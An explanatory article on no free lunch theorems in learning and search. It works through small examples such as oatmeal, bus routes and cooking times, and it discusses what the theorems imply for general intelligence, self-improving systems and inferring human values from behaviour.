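# Do no free lunch theorems limit self-improving systems or the learning of human values?

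## The question and the ideas it rests on

No free lunch theorems are mathematical results about learning and search. In their best-known form, they show that no prediction method beats any other on average across all possible problems, and that the same holds for methods of searching for a good solution. They date from the 1990s, and people have since used them to argue about how far artificial intelligence can go.

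The broadest of these arguments is that every intelligence, human or artificial, has to be a specialist, because a learner that beats chance on some problems must fall below chance on others. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) use the theorem to argue that building an artificial general intelligence (AGI) whose scope is everything computable is unfeasible. According to AISafety.info, a website that explains AI safety to newcomers, some people go further and conclude that worries about AGI are overblown.

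The same theorems are also used to argue that machines cannot improve themselves without limit. Such a machine has to find better designs among an enormous number of possibilities, and if no search method beats blind guessing across all problems, nothing guarantees that it will keep finding them. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, lists this among the obstacles, arguing that we have no information to narrow the space of possible minds.

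The remaining argument is that an AI could not learn human values from behaviour alone. It could watch everything a person does and still not know which actions served the person's aims and which were mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved a version of this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* and called it a No Free Lunch theorem.

The name "no free lunch" covers different kinds of results. The arguments about general intelligence and self-improvement appeal to theorems that compare methods by averaging their performance over all possible problems ("averaging theorems"). The theorem about values concerns what one person's behaviour can reveal, not the average performance of methods. Many incompatible accounts of what the person wants fit the same behaviour exactly. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that their theorem about values, unlike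 other no free lunch results, still holds when simple explanations are preferred.

### Predicting what comes next

*The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) gives the example of someone who eats a bowl of oatmeal every day and tries, on waking, to predict whether that day's bowl will be tasty (T) or not (N), knowing only how the earlier bowls turned out. The target function is the unknown rule that assigns an output to every input. Here the inputs are days and the outputs are T and N, so over three days there are eight possible target functions, from TTT to NNN. The bowls already eaten are the training data. The days still to come are unseen cases, which are inputs that were not in the data.

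A learning algorithm is any rule that turns data into a prediction. For three breakfasts, it must specify a prediction for each of seven possible records (no bowls yet, T, N, TT, TN, NT and NN). Each prediction is either T or N, so there are 2<sup>7</sup>, or 128, possible algorithms. Some predict more of the same, others predict a change after two bowls alike, and one always predicts T. All 128 count as learning algorithms in this setting, even those that don't learn in the ordinary sense.

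If the first two bowls were tasty, two target functions still fit, TTT and TTN, and they differ on the third morning. To forecast the third bowl, a learner needs a prior, which is the set of probabilities it gives to the possible target functions before it sees any data. A uniform prior gives each of the eight a probability of 1/8, so TTT and TTN remain equally likely, and the probability that the third bowl is tasty is 1/2, as it was before any data. Another prior might give 1/4 each to TTT and NNN, and 1/12 to each of the six mixed sequences. After two tasty bowls, the probability of a third would then be 1/4 divided by the sum of 1/4 and 1/12, which is 3/4. With a prior weighted towards change, the probability after the same two bowls would be below 1/2.

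The prior that yields 3/4 comes from Laplace's rule of succession, which treats each bowl as the toss of a coin of unknown bias and starts by holding every bias equally likely. After *a* tasty bowls and *b* disappointing ones, the rule gives the next bowl a probability of (*a* + 1)/(*a* + *b* + 2) of being tasty. *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research non-profit, uses the rule as its working example in answering an essay by Chollet, the developer of the Keras deep-learning software. If a coin lands heads, tails, tails over and over, the rule settles on a one-third chance of heads for every toss, because it counts heads and tails but ignores their order. A person who spots the pattern can predict nearly every toss. A uniform prior over sequences allows no learning, so even after a thousand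 heads in a row it gives the next toss an even chance of heads.

Inductive bias is whatever makes a learner prefer some predictions about unseen cases to others that fit the data equally well. A prior is one way to express such a bias. A learner without an explicit prior can still have a built-in bias, for instance because it can represent only a limited set of rules.

*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) gives a numerical example. Inputs and outputs are whole numbers from 0 to 18, with arithmetic that wraps round at 19 as hours do on a clock. The task is to predict the output for 0 from three observations: 4 goes to 4, 8 goes to 8, and 11 goes to 11. The rule "output equals input" gives 0. The rule *x* + (*x* − 4)(*x* − 8)(*x* − 11) gives 9, and it fits the data just as well because the product is zero at each observed input.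 Almost everyone finds the second rule contrived, but that preference does not come from the data. Nor can it be defended on the grounds that the first rule belongs to a smaller family, because the first rule is one of the 361 straight lines available in this arithmetic and the second is one of the 361 formulas that share its two leading terms.

A learner can pick up part of its bias through meta-learning, which is learning from past problems how to learn on new ones. A traveller who has eaten oatmeal in forty hotels, and has noticed that kitchens rarely change their recipe, will expect the third bowl at a new hotel to match the first two. Ebtekar and colleagues point out that people commonly defend a bias by citing earlier problems on which it worked, and that evolution can be seen as a very long process of meta-learning.

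### Searching for the best input

Search is a related problem. Suppose the person at breakfast now cooks the oatmeal and wants to find the best cooking time between one and thirty minutes. The target function assigns a tastiness score to each cooking time. The cook does not know this function and can test only one cooking time each morning.

Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, model search in this way. A search algorithm is a rule that takes the inputs tried so far, together with their scores, and picks an input it has not yet tried. They judge an algorithm by the scores it has collected after a given number of tries, for example by the best score. Returning to an old input does not count as another try, and the model ignores computing time. The sets of possible inputs and possible scores are finite, as they always are on a digital computer.

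Hill climbing, a familiar algorithm, tries an input close to the best one found so far. If four minutes was good, the cook tries five. Random search picks an untried time at random. Hill climbing makes sense to most people because they expect similar cooking times to give similar oatmeal. That expectation has the same function as an inductive bias in prediction, which is to link inputs already tried to those not yet tried.

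A learner estimates the whole target function from a fixed set of data, whereas a search algorithm chooses its own data and looks only for an input with a high score (or a low one, if the aim is to minimize the score). How well either one does depends on which target functions are likely. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, describes that dependence through a prior over target functions, which the designers of search algorithms usually choose without writing it down. For example, researchers who study the travelling salesman problem (finding the shortest round trip through a set of cities) typically use one algorithm on every instance. They act as if they knew only that the problem was of this type, and their algorithm suits whatever mixture of instances interests them.

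### Hume's problem of induction

The Scottish philosopher David Hume raised the difficulty about unseen cases in *A Treatise of Human Nature* in 1739 and again, more briefly, in *An Enquiry concerning Human Understanding* in 1748. Henderson's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *The Problem of Induction*, reconstructs the argument around Hume's example of bread. All bread of a certain appearance has nourished people so far, so they expect the next loaf to do the same. On Hume's account, this inference relies on a principle of uniformity, that unobserved cases resemble observed ones. Pure reasoning cannot support the principle, because the course of nature could change tomorrow without contradiction. Experience cannot support it either, because any argument from past experience to the future already assumes it. Hume concluded that people make such inferences out of custom, or habit,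 and that reason does not justify them. Wolpert presents the no free lunch theorems as, loosely, a formal version of this concern.

### Measuring simplicity

A common answer to the question of which bias to adopt is Occam's razor, the rule of preferring simple explanations. Using the rule in a theorem requires a measure of simplicity. The most general candidate is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces an object in a given programming language.

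HTHTHTHTHTHTHTHTHTHTHTHT

HTTHHHTHTTTTHTHHTHHHTTHT

A program for the patterned string can be "print HT twelve times". The other string looks like a record of coin tosses, and the only obvious way to produce it is to write it out in full. With strings this short, the saving is small. If both strings were a million letters long, the program for the patterned one would hardly grow, since only the number of repetitions would change, while the program for a truly random string would still be roughly as long as the string itself.

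The measure depends on the programming language. Switching languages changes the complexity of any object by at most a fixed amount, the length of a program that translates one language into the other. Armstrong and Mindermann note that this amount can be arbitrarily large. Someone could design a language in which a chosen complicated object has a one-character program.

Solomonoff induction uses this notion of simplicity to make predictions from a weighted mixture of all programs, giving shorter programs more weight. No computer can carry it out exactly, so theorists treat it as an ideal to compare real learners against.

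### Systems that change themselves, and agents that want things

A self-improving system searches for changes to its own design or training and adopts those it judges better. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) reduces this to a loop in which one part of the system proposes a replacement for the current program and a gate, such as a set of tests or an automated reviewer, accepts or rejects it. The paper distinguishes the gate's verdict from the new program's true quality, which may depend on how the program behaves over an unlimited future and may be impossible to compute.

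The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) traces concrete algorithms for self-improvement back to Jürgen Schmidhuber's work in 1987. His later Gödel Machine, from 2003, is a theoretical design that rewrites its own code only after proving that the rewrite will raise its expected success. More recent systems test their changes instead of proving that they will help. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, which *Hyperagents* (2026) takes as its starting point, agents propose changes to their own code and evaluate the results. Successful variants go into an archive, and later modifications start from those variants. In search terms, the possible modifications are the inputs and their quality is the target function.

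The argument about values uses three terms to describe an agent. A policy is what the agent does in every situation. A reward function assigns a number to each outcome or action to represent how much the agent wants it; Armstrong and Mindermann use numbers from −1 to 1. The planner is the process, rational or not, that turns a reward function into a policy. If *R* is the reward function, *p* the planner and π the policy, then *p*(*R*) = π.

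An observer sees at most the policy. Someone who eats oatmeal every morning may love oatmeal and choose well, or may prefer toast and eat oatmeal out of habit. The policy is the same in both cases, but the reward function and the planner differ. Inverse reinforcement learning is the attempt to infer the reward function from behaviour. A normative assumption is an assumption about what a person wants, or about what counts as a mistake by that person, that no observation of behaviour can establish.

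### A short history of the name

*No Free Lunch Theorems*, a website on the subject, begins its history with Hume and lists Mitchell's 1980 work as an early demonstration that learning without bias is futile. Schaffer (1994), in *A Conservation Law for Generalization Performance*, proved that good performance in some learning situations must be offset by equally bad performance in others. David Wolpert had published an early version of the result in 1992 and gave a fuller treatment in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms* (1996). According to Sterkenburg and Grünwald, Wolpert credits the computer scientist David Haussler with the name, which plays on the saying that there is no such thing as a free lunch. Wolpert and Macready extended the theorems to search in 1997 and kept the name because an algorithm that does well on one class of problems does correspondingly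 worse on the rest. By the summer of 2020, their paper had more than 10,000 citations. During those years, the theorems were also used more often in arguments about AI. Yampolskiy's list of obstacles to self-improvement appeared in 2015, and in 2017 Chollet cited the theorem against both general intelligence and an "intelligence explosion" (a runaway process of self-improvement). Armstrong and Mindermann's separate result on values also dates from 2017. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, is a co-author of the 2026 paper by Goldfeder and colleagues.

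## What the theorems prove

The learning theorems of Schaffer and Wolpert and the search theorem of Wolpert and Macready all rest on counting arguments. In a small enough case, a reader can write out every possible target function and check the result by hand.

### Predicting unseen cases

A visitor wants to know which of a town's eight bus routes run on Sundays. The visitor has looked up routes 1 to 5 and found that the first four run and the fifth does not. Routes 6, 7 and 8 are the unseen cases. A target function here gives each route a yes (Y) or a no (N), so there are 2<sup>8</sup>, or 256, target functions. Eight of them agree with the five known answers, one for each way of filling in the last three. The table lists those eight and shows how many routes each of three forecasts would get right.

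| True answers for routes 6, 7, 8 | Forecast YYY | Forecast NNN | Forecast YNY |
|---|---|---|---|
| YYY | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| YYN | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| YNY | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| YNN | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| NYY | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| NYN | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| NNY | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| NNN | 0 | 3 | 1 |

Each forecast's column adds up to 12, an average of 1.5 correct answers out of 3. The other five possible forecasts have the same total. Route 7, for example, runs in four of the eight completions and not in the other four, so any forecast for it is right four times. The same is true of the other two routes, so every forecast gets 12 correct answers over the eight completions.

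The visitor's method makes no difference. The data are the same in all eight rows, so a learning algorithm must make the same forecast in each, and any forecast averages 1.5 across them. A visitor who tosses a coin for each route also averages 1.5. The result doesn't depend on what the visitor found for routes 1 to 5. Different findings would leave eight other functions with the same average, so the result holds over all 256.

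Ebtekar and colleagues give the general count. Suppose there are *n* inputs and *k* possible outputs, and the learner has seen *m* of the inputs. Then *k*<sup>*n*−*m*</sup> functions fit the data. At any unseen input, each possible output occurs in *k*<sup>*n*−*m*−1</sup> of those functions, which is one in *k* of them. So averaged over these functions, every learner is right on 1/*k* of the unseen inputs. In the earlier puzzle with whole numbers from 0 to 18, about 288 quintillion functions fit the three observations, and about 15 quintillion of them give each of the 19 possible answers for the input 0.

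Holding back some data as a test does not help either. Suppose the visitor sets aside the answers for routes 4 and 5, then picks functions at random from those that fit routes 1 to 3 until one also fits routes 4 and 5. That function is equally likely to have any of the eight possible completions for routes 6, 7 and 8, so the visitor has learned nothing about those routes. Ebtekar and colleagues make this point about statisticians who test one hypothesis after another. Testing helps them only if something other than the data guides which hypotheses they try first.

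The scores in the table follow Schaffer's conservation law when measured against the 1.5 that chance would give. The forecast YYY is 1.5 above chance in one row, 0.5 above in three, 0.5 below in three and 1.5 below in one, and these differences add up to zero. In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2024) summarise the theorems as showing that, for yes-or-no problems in general, every learner has an average accuracy of 50% on unseen examples.

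### Best fit and worst fit

Suppose the visitor considers only two hypotheses, that every route runs on Sundays and that none does. The first is right about four of the five known routes and the second about one. A sensible visitor picks the hypothesis that fits better and forecasts YYY, while a perverse visitor picks the other and forecasts NNN. Both forecasts average 1.5 in the table, and each beats the other in four of the eight rows.

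Any two forecasts tie in the same way. Reversing the true answers in any completion on every route where the forecasts disagree makes them swap scores. Each completion on which the first forecast does better is therefore matched by one on which the second does better by the same margin. In this sense, Wolpert wrote in 1996, there are "as many" target functions on which one algorithm does better as on which the other does. He noted that this applies to cross-validation (choosing between algorithms by how well they predict held-back data) and its opposite.

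Wolpert's earlier paper, *On the Connection between In-sample Testing and Generalization Error*, proves that a priori reasoning alone cannot justify a link between fitting the training data and predicting well on other data. On this view, anyone who fits a hypothesis to data and then relies on it is making an assumption about the physical universe.

These results depend on Wolpert's use of off-training-set error, which counts only mistakes on unseen cases. If the visitor's score included all eight routes, the best-fitting hypothesis would average 5.5 correct answers and the worst-fitting one 2.5, because the first is right about four known routes and the second about one. Fitting the data therefore helps when old cases come up again, but the theorem applies only to new cases.

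The penalty for a mistake matters too. So far every wrong answer has counted the same, which statisticians call zero-one loss. In a 1995 working paper, Wolpert points out that under other penalties, some algorithms can do better on average than others. Suppose the visitor has to predict how many buses an hour a route runs, the answer can be 0, 1 or 2, and the penalty is the square of the error. Over the three possible answers, the average penalty is 2/3 for a guess of 1 and 5/3 for a guess of 0. The guess of 1 is better on average, but the visitor can make it without looking up any routes, so this advantage does not come from learning.

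### Searching without repeats

For search, we can return to the cook who wants to find the best cooking time for oatmeal. Suppose there are only three cooking times, short, medium and long. Each gives either good oatmeal (1) or bad oatmeal (0), so there are eight possible target functions. Two cooks, Ada and Ben, search differently. Ada always tries short, then medium, then long. Ben starts with long. If the result is good, he tries medium, then short; if it is bad, he tries short, then medium.

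| True scores (short, medium, long) | Scores Ada sees, in order | Ada's tries to first 1 | Scores Ben sees, in order | Ben's tries to first 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 000 | none found | 000 | none found |
| 001 | 001 | 3 | 100 | 1 |
| 010 | 010 | 2 | 001 | 3 |
| 011 | 011 | 2 | 110 | 1 |
| 100 | 100 | 1 | 010 | 2 |
| 101 | 101 | 1 | 101 | 1 |
| 110 | 110 | 1 | 011 | 2 |
| 111 | 111 | 1 | 111 | 1 |

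Ben's sequences are the same eight as Ada's in a different order. Over the seven functions that contain a 1, each cook needs 11 tries in total. Sroka (2026) runs larger experiments with a similar set-up. The functions take two values, the searches differ only in the order of evaluation, and the score is based on when a search first reaches the best value.

The two lists have to match because the target function can be worked out from the scores a cook saw. Suppose Ben saw 0, then 1, then 0. He always starts with long, so long scored 0. After a bad result he tries short, so short scored 1, and medium must have scored the final 0. Only the function 100 could have given Ben that sequence.

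The same reasoning works for any search method that never repeats an input and makes no random choices. Its first input is fixed. The first score determines its second input, the first two scores determine its third, and so on. Two different target functions therefore can never give the same full sequence of scores. With *n* inputs and *k* possible scores, there are *k*<sup>*n*</sup> functions and *k*<sup>*n*</sup> possible sequences, so every sequence occurs exactly once. All such methods therefore produce the same collection of sequences and differ only in which function gives which sequence.

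If the search stops after *m* tries, each possible sequence of *m* scores comes from exactly *k*<sup>*n*−*m*</sup> functions. Any measure of performance that depends only on those scores, such as the number of tries needed to reach a given score, therefore has the same average for every method.

Wolpert and Macready prove the theorem by induction on the number of tries. The first input is fixed, and each score occurs there in the same number of functions. Suppose the claim holds for the first *m* tries. The next input is new, and among the functions that agree with everything seen so far, each possible score occurs there equally often. The choice of input therefore cannot affect the chances of any score. The same argument covers methods that use random choices, because the chances are the same whichever input is picked at random. The requirement not to repeat an input is not very restrictive.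 *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization* notes that a method can satisfy it by keeping a database of the inputs it has already tried.

In *A No Free Lunch Result for Optimization and Its Implications*, Smith (2009) compares a target function to a landscape. If all possible landscapes are equally likely, then even when the part a searcher has crossed is smooth and level, the rest is as likely to be completely random as to stay smooth. So a searcher who always moves to the highest neighbouring point finds high ground no sooner, on average, than one who always moves to the lowest.

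According to *Evaluation of Evolutionary and Genetic Optimizers*, the better-known no free lunch theorems are reinventions of basic results in probability. When all functions count equally, the scores at different inputs behave like independent random draws, and choosing the order of the draws cannot change their statistics. The search theorem is still true, but its proof uses almost nothing specific to search.

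Two methods with equal averages can still differ on particular functions. Ben is two tries faster than Ada on 001 and one try faster on 011. Ada is one try faster on 010, 100 and 110. Each cook gains three tries in total, but Ben is sometimes ahead by two tries, while Ada is never ahead by more than one. Wolpert and Macready call this asymmetry a "head-to-head minimax distinction" and point out that their theorem allows it. A cook who cared most about avoiding a large loss against a rival might have a reason to prefer Ben's method, even with all functions counting equally. Little was known in 1997 about how common such asymmetries are.

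Wolpert and Macready also use the theorem for calculation. Since the average is the same for every method, they can work it out for whichever method is easiest to analyse. Suppose there are thirty cooking times and scores run from 1 to 100. The chance that a single try scores 95 or less is 0.95, so after 20 tries the best score is above 95 for 1 − 0.95<sup>20</sup>, or about 64%, of all possible functions. The figure is the same for hill climbing, random search and any more elaborate method. Wolpert and Macready propose such figures as a minimum benchmark. A method that improves no faster than this on a real problem has done no better than expected on a randomly chosen function, so it is hard to claim that it suits the problem.

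A second theorem in the same paper covers target functions that change during the search, as when the cook's stove gets hotter every day. Averaged over all the ways the function could change, methods again perform equally, apart from the first try. This result depends on averaging over all kinds of change. If the cook knows that the scores shift by one place each morning, a search that moves with them gets the same score every day, while other searches do not.

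### A bad task for every learner

Machine learning textbooks often use the name "no free lunch" for a different theorem. In *Understanding Machine Learning*, Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014) prove that there can be no universal learner, meaning a learner that can handle any task without prior knowledge.

Their theorem concerns yes-or-no labels. A task consists of a source of random examples and a target function that labels them. The learner sees *m* labelled examples from the source, and its error is the probability that it mislabels a fresh example from the same source. If *m* is less than half the number of possible inputs, then for every learner there is a task on which its error is at least 1/8 with probability at least 1/7, even though the target function has zero error.

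For example, if a clinic describes each patient by twenty yes-or-no facts, there are 1,048,576 possible descriptions. For any learner, even one trained on half a million patients, there is some rule linking descriptions to a disease on which the learner has at least a one-in-seven chance of misdiagnosing at least an eighth of new patients.

The proof starts with a set of 2*m* equally likely inputs and every possible way of labelling them. A sample of *m* examples leaves at least *m* of these inputs unseen. For any unseen input, the labellings can be paired so that the two in each pair differ only there. Both labellings in a pair give the learner the same data, so it makes the same prediction, which is wrong for exactly one of them. The learner is therefore wrong half the time on unseen inputs, averaged over all labellings. At least half of the inputs are unseen, so its average error over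 the whole set is at least 1/4.

If the learner's expected error, averaged over all labellings, is at least 1/4, then it must be at least 1/4 on at least one labelling, which is the bad task. It follows that the chance of an error of 1/8 or more on that task is at least 1/7. Suppose the chance were below 1/7. Even if the error were 1 in all those cases and 1/8 in all the others, the expected error would be less than 1/7 + (6/7 × 1/8) = 1/4, which contradicts the lower bound of 1/4.

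Hirata (2026), in *No-free-lunch theorem for machine learning*, gives a version of this proof that a computer has checked line by line. The exact constants are not important, and the lower bound on the expected error rises when the sample is small compared with the number of possible inputs. In an exercise, Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David ask readers to show that if the sample is less than a tenth of the possible inputs, some task has an expected error of at least 45%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

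Another learner can succeed on the task where the first one fails. Without this condition the theorem would be trivial, because every learner would fail if the labels were coin tosses. The simplest successful learner ignores the data and always predicts with the right function. A less artificial learner picks the best-fitting function from a limited list that includes the right one, and the number of examples it needs grows only with the logarithm of the list's length. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David conclude that a learner needs prior knowledge of its task, and they express that knowledge by restricting the functions it considers.

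This worst-case theorem guarantees that each learner has at least one bad task. Unlike an averaging theorem, it does not require all learners to have the same average error, so one learner can be better than another overall. Goldblum and colleagues point out that it also differs in measuring error on all examples, including those the learner has already seen. That is why the average error in the proof is at least 1/4 rather than 1/2.

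The worst-case theorem also makes no assumption about how likely different tasks are. The proof uses a uniform average only to show that a bad task exists, so the theorem holds even if real tasks are not spread evenly over all possible functions. However, the bad task may never arise in practice, and the theorem does not show how often a learner will meet one.

### Performance as a match between method and world

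Wolpert and Macready give a formula for how a method's performance depends on which target functions are likely. Wolpert sets it out again in his 2020 paper and treats it as more basic than the no free lunch theorems themselves. If *P*(*f*) is the probability that the world presents the target function *f*, then

expected performance = Σ<sub>*f*</sub> *P*(*f*) × (performance of the method on *f*)

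The symbol Σ<sub>*f*</sub> means to work out the product for every target function and add up the results. Such a sum is called an inner product of two lists of numbers. One list contains the probability of each function in the world, and the other contains the method's performance on each function. Neither list depends on the other. A method does well when it scores well on the likely functions. Wolpert describes such a method as "aligned" with the distribution of problems.

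Which cook finds good oatmeal faster depends on the kitchen. Suppose that longer cooking never makes the oatmeal worse, and that the true function is 001 or 011 with equal probability. Ada needs three tries for the first and two for the second, an average of 2.5, while Ben needs one for either. Suppose instead that a hotter stove burns anything left on too long, and that the true function is 100 or 110 with equal probability. Then Ada needs one try and Ben needs two. If all eight functions are equally likely, the cooks do equally well.

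Wolpert and Macready also describe the formula geometrically. Ada's first two scores are 0 and then 1 on the functions 010 and 011, and Ben's are 0 and then 1 on 100 and 110. Each cook's pair can be written as a list of eight numbers, one for each possible function, with a 1 for each function in the pair and a 0 for each of the others. Both lists contain exactly two 1s, as every method's list must by the search theorem. As arrows in eight-dimensional space, the lists have the same length and make the same angle with the diagonal, which represents the uniform average. But they point in different directions, so a non-uniform *P*(*f*) can lie closer to one than to the other.

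A similar formula applies to learning, using the probabilities of the target functions given the training data. Suppose that in the visitor's town the completion YYY has probability 1/2 and the other seven have probability 1/14 each, perhaps because one company runs all three routes. The forecast YYY then gets 3/2 + 9/14, or about 2.1, routes right on average, and NNN gets about 0.9. The sensible visitor now does much better than the perverse one, but only because of an assumption about the town that does not follow from the five known answers.

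One of the first objections to the averaging theorems was that they ignore how likely each target function is. *For Every Generalization Action, Is There Really an Equal and Opposite Reaction?*, a reply to Schaffer's conservation law, accepts that the law is true but argues that its unweighted sum of performance over all target functions is relevant only in a uniformly random universe. The reply proposes expected performance as a more meaningful measure.

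Wolpert agrees that the uniform average does not describe the world, and writes that the theorems should "in no sense" be taken as advocating a uniform distribution. He and Macready had already written in 1997 that the problems practitioners face are certainly not uniformly distributed, and that they chose the uniform distribution mainly for theoretical reasons. He uses the average in proofs to compare how a method performs on different sets of functions. For any set, a method's total performance inside the set plus its total outside equals a constant that is the same for every method.

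For the cooks, the constant is 11 tries in total across the seven functions other than 000, on which they tie. Ben needs two tries in total on 001 and 011, and Ada needs five, so Ben must need nine on the other five functions and Ada six. This holds whether or not all eight functions are equally likely. But anyone who recommends Ben's method needs a reason to expect functions like 001 and 011.

Both sides accept the mathematics, so their dispute is about its relevance. The reply to Schaffer is right that a total over all functions does not predict how well a learner will do in a world where some functions are more likely than others. Wolpert adds that knowing the world is not uniform does not by itself help anyone choose a method. A cook who knows that some functions are more likely, but not which ones, has no reason to prefer Ben's method to Ada's. Wolpert and Macready conclude that a problem's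 structure justifies a choice of algorithm only if one knows the structure and the algorithm reflects it. They support this with a version of the theorem that averages over all possible distributions *P*(*f*).

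## Where the theorems stop applying

Wolpert and Macready's search theorem gives all possible target functions equal weight. It also assumes that the set of inputs is finite, that a search method never tries the same input twice, and that it learns about the function only from the scores it collects.

### Sets of problems on which all methods tie

Search methods can perform equally on sets much smaller than the set of all functions. Schumacher, Vose and Whitley showed in 2001 that if every function in a set is equally likely, all search methods perform equally on it, by every measure of performance, if and only if the set is closed under permutation. A set is closed under permutation if shuffling which input gets which score in any of its functions always gives a function that is also in the set. *A No-Free-Lunch Theorem for Non-Uniform Distributions of Target Functions* (Igel and Toussaint,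 2004) builds on this result.

With Ada and Ben's three cooking times (short, medium and long), the functions 001, 010 and 100 each have one good time. Shuffling the scores of any of these functions gives one of the three, so the set is closed. Ada needs 3, 2 and 1 tries on them and Ben needs 1, 3 and 2, so each needs 6 in total. If something about the kitchen rules out 100, the remaining pair is not closed, and Ada needs 5 tries in total while Ben needs 4.

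In a closed set, a cook may know how many good cooking times are left but not where they are, because every arrangement of the remaining scores is still equally likely. *Minimal Conditions for Beneficial Local Search* (2021) gives this as the key to the proof.

If a set is not closed, some measure of performance will separate two methods, but it may not be a measure anyone cares about. Suppose a set contains 001 but not 100. A cook who tries short, medium and long in that order sees the scores 0, 0, 1 on 001, while a cook who goes in the reverse order would see that sequence only on 100. A measure that awards a point for exactly that sequence favours the first cook, though it rewards finding the good oatmeal last. Methods can still tie on more natural measures. In the pair 011 and 100, which is not closed, each cooking time is good in exactly one function, so a cook with only one morning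 to experiment has the same chance of success whatever time they choose.

Two particular methods can tie by every measure even on a set that is not closed. On 011, Ada sees the scores 0, 1, 1 and Ben sees 1, 1, 0, and on 110 their scores are swapped. But a cook who starts with medium finds good oatmeal on the first try in both cases. McDermott (2019), in *When and Why Metaheuristics Researchers Can Ignore "No Free Lunch" Theorems*, reviews refined theorems about such smaller sets. He argues that they add no practical limit, because nobody has used them to show that a method loses to random search on problems people want to solve.

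### How many sets are closed

Functions with the same number of good times form a group, and a closed set must include either all of a group or none of it. With three cooking times there are four groups, for zero, one, two and three good times, so there are 2<sup>4</sup> − 1 = 15 nonempty closed sets. The eight functions form 2<sup>8</sup> − 1 = 255 nonempty sets, so about 6% of them are closed.

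Igel and Toussaint, in *On Classes of Functions for which No Free Lunch Results Hold*, prove the general formula. With *n* inputs and *k* possible scores, the share of closed sets is

(2<sup>*G*</sup> − 1) / (2<sup>*F*</sup> − 1)

where *F* = *k*<sup>*n*</sup> is the number of functions and *G* is the number of groups, which equals the number of ways to choose *n* things from *n* + *k* − 1. For eight inputs and two scores, there are 256 functions but only nine groups. The share is 511/(2<sup>256</sup> − 1), or about 4 in 10<sup>75</sup>.

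The rarity of closed sets does not show that the theorem is irrelevant in practice, because the problems people face are not chosen at random. With eight inputs and two possible scores, a random choice would have about a 1 in 10<sup>77</sup> chance of picking any particular set, including the one people actually face. McDermott makes this objection, citing Whitley and Watson. Igel and Toussaint themselves ask whether the closed sets might be the ones that matter.

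Their better argument is that real problems have structure that shuffling the scores can destroy. Suppose there are thirty cooking times, and one extra minute never turns the best possible bowl into the worst. Some shuffle of the scores would put the best and worst bowls a minute apart, so the set of functions that obey this rule is not closed under shuffling. A set is also not closed if all its functions have fewer local minima (inputs that score lower than all their neighbours) than a shuffle could produce.

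McDermott gives an example from the travelling salesman problem with six cities, where the shortest round trip costs 6 and the longest costs 32. There are six ways to swap two neighbouring cities on the shortest trip, and each gives a trip that costs 8. If we exchange the costs of the shortest and longest trips and leave the rest alone, no map with non-negative distances can produce the result. Each of the six altered trips keeps four of the original trip's six legs, and each of those legs appears in four of the altered trips, so their costs would have to add up to at least 4 × 32 = 128. But they add up to 48. The set of travelling salesman problems on six cities is therefore not closed under permutation.

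### Unequal probabilities

Igel and Toussaint's 2004 paper extends the theorem to cases where functions are not all equally likely. All methods perform equally well by every measure if and only if functions in the same group have the same probability, even if that probability differs between groups.

Suppose each function with one good time has probability 1/4 and each function with two has probability 1/12. The cooks now know that good times are probably scarce, but not where to look. Ada and Ben both need just over 1.8 tries on average. So pointing out that real problems are not uniformly distributed is not enough to show that the theorems don't apply, as Wolpert also stresses. The probability has to depend on which inputs get the good scores.

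Streeter (2003) found the extended theorem independently and, in *Two Broad Classes of Functions for Which a No Free Lunch Result …*, also states its condition in terms of learning. All methods tie if and only if, whatever a searcher has seen so far, the chance of any given score is the same for every untried input. He imagines testing a thousand designs from each of two families, with the first family averaging 0.7 and the second 0.3. If the condition held, a searcher would have to treat this difference as a coincidence, with no reason to bet that the next design from the first family will beat the next one from the second. Most people would take that bet on many real problems, and anyone who thinks they are right is rejecting the theorem's condition.

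But rejecting the condition does not identify a good method. Streeter acknowledges that his results show only that some methods differ by some measure, not that any method beats random search. Showing that one does requires a more specific assumption. *Minimal Conditions for Beneficial Local Search* proposes one about the scores of neighbouring inputs, and uses it to prove that local search beats blind search in certain circumstances.

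### Functions with short descriptions

A computer can only work with a function if it can calculate the function's scores. Streeter considers a search over 500-byte designs with 4-byte scores. A full table of scores would take 2<sup>4005</sup> bits, a number with more than 1,200 digits. In practice, a program of perhaps tens of megabytes calculates the scores, so real target functions of this kind are extremely compressible.

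Streeter uses a counting argument to prove that the set of all functions with programs up to a given length is usually not closed. Suppose there are a thousand cooking times, one for each second, and the oatmeal is good at every even-numbered second. A short program can express that rule. There are about 2.7 × 10<sup>299</sup> ways to shuffle its scores, but fewer than 10<sup>299</sup> programs of up to 124 characters, at eight bits per character. Some of the shuffled functions must need longer programs, so the set of functions with programs of up to 124 characters contains the rule but not all its shuffles.

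The limit on length can be very large. For 32-byte inputs and one-byte scores, the set is not closed for any limit between the few dozen bytes that a simple rule needs and 9.26 × 10<sup>77</sup> bits. Streeter compares the upper figure with the number of atoms in the universe, which he puts at about 10<sup>80</sup>.

However, a set can be closed even if every function in it is simple. "Needle in a haystack" functions score 1 at a single input and 0 everywhere else. Each can be described by the needle's position alone, but the set of all of them is closed. In a passage that the website *No Free Lunch Theorems* quotes, Schumacher, Vose and Whitley make the general point that whether methods tie on a set does not depend on whether the set is compressible.

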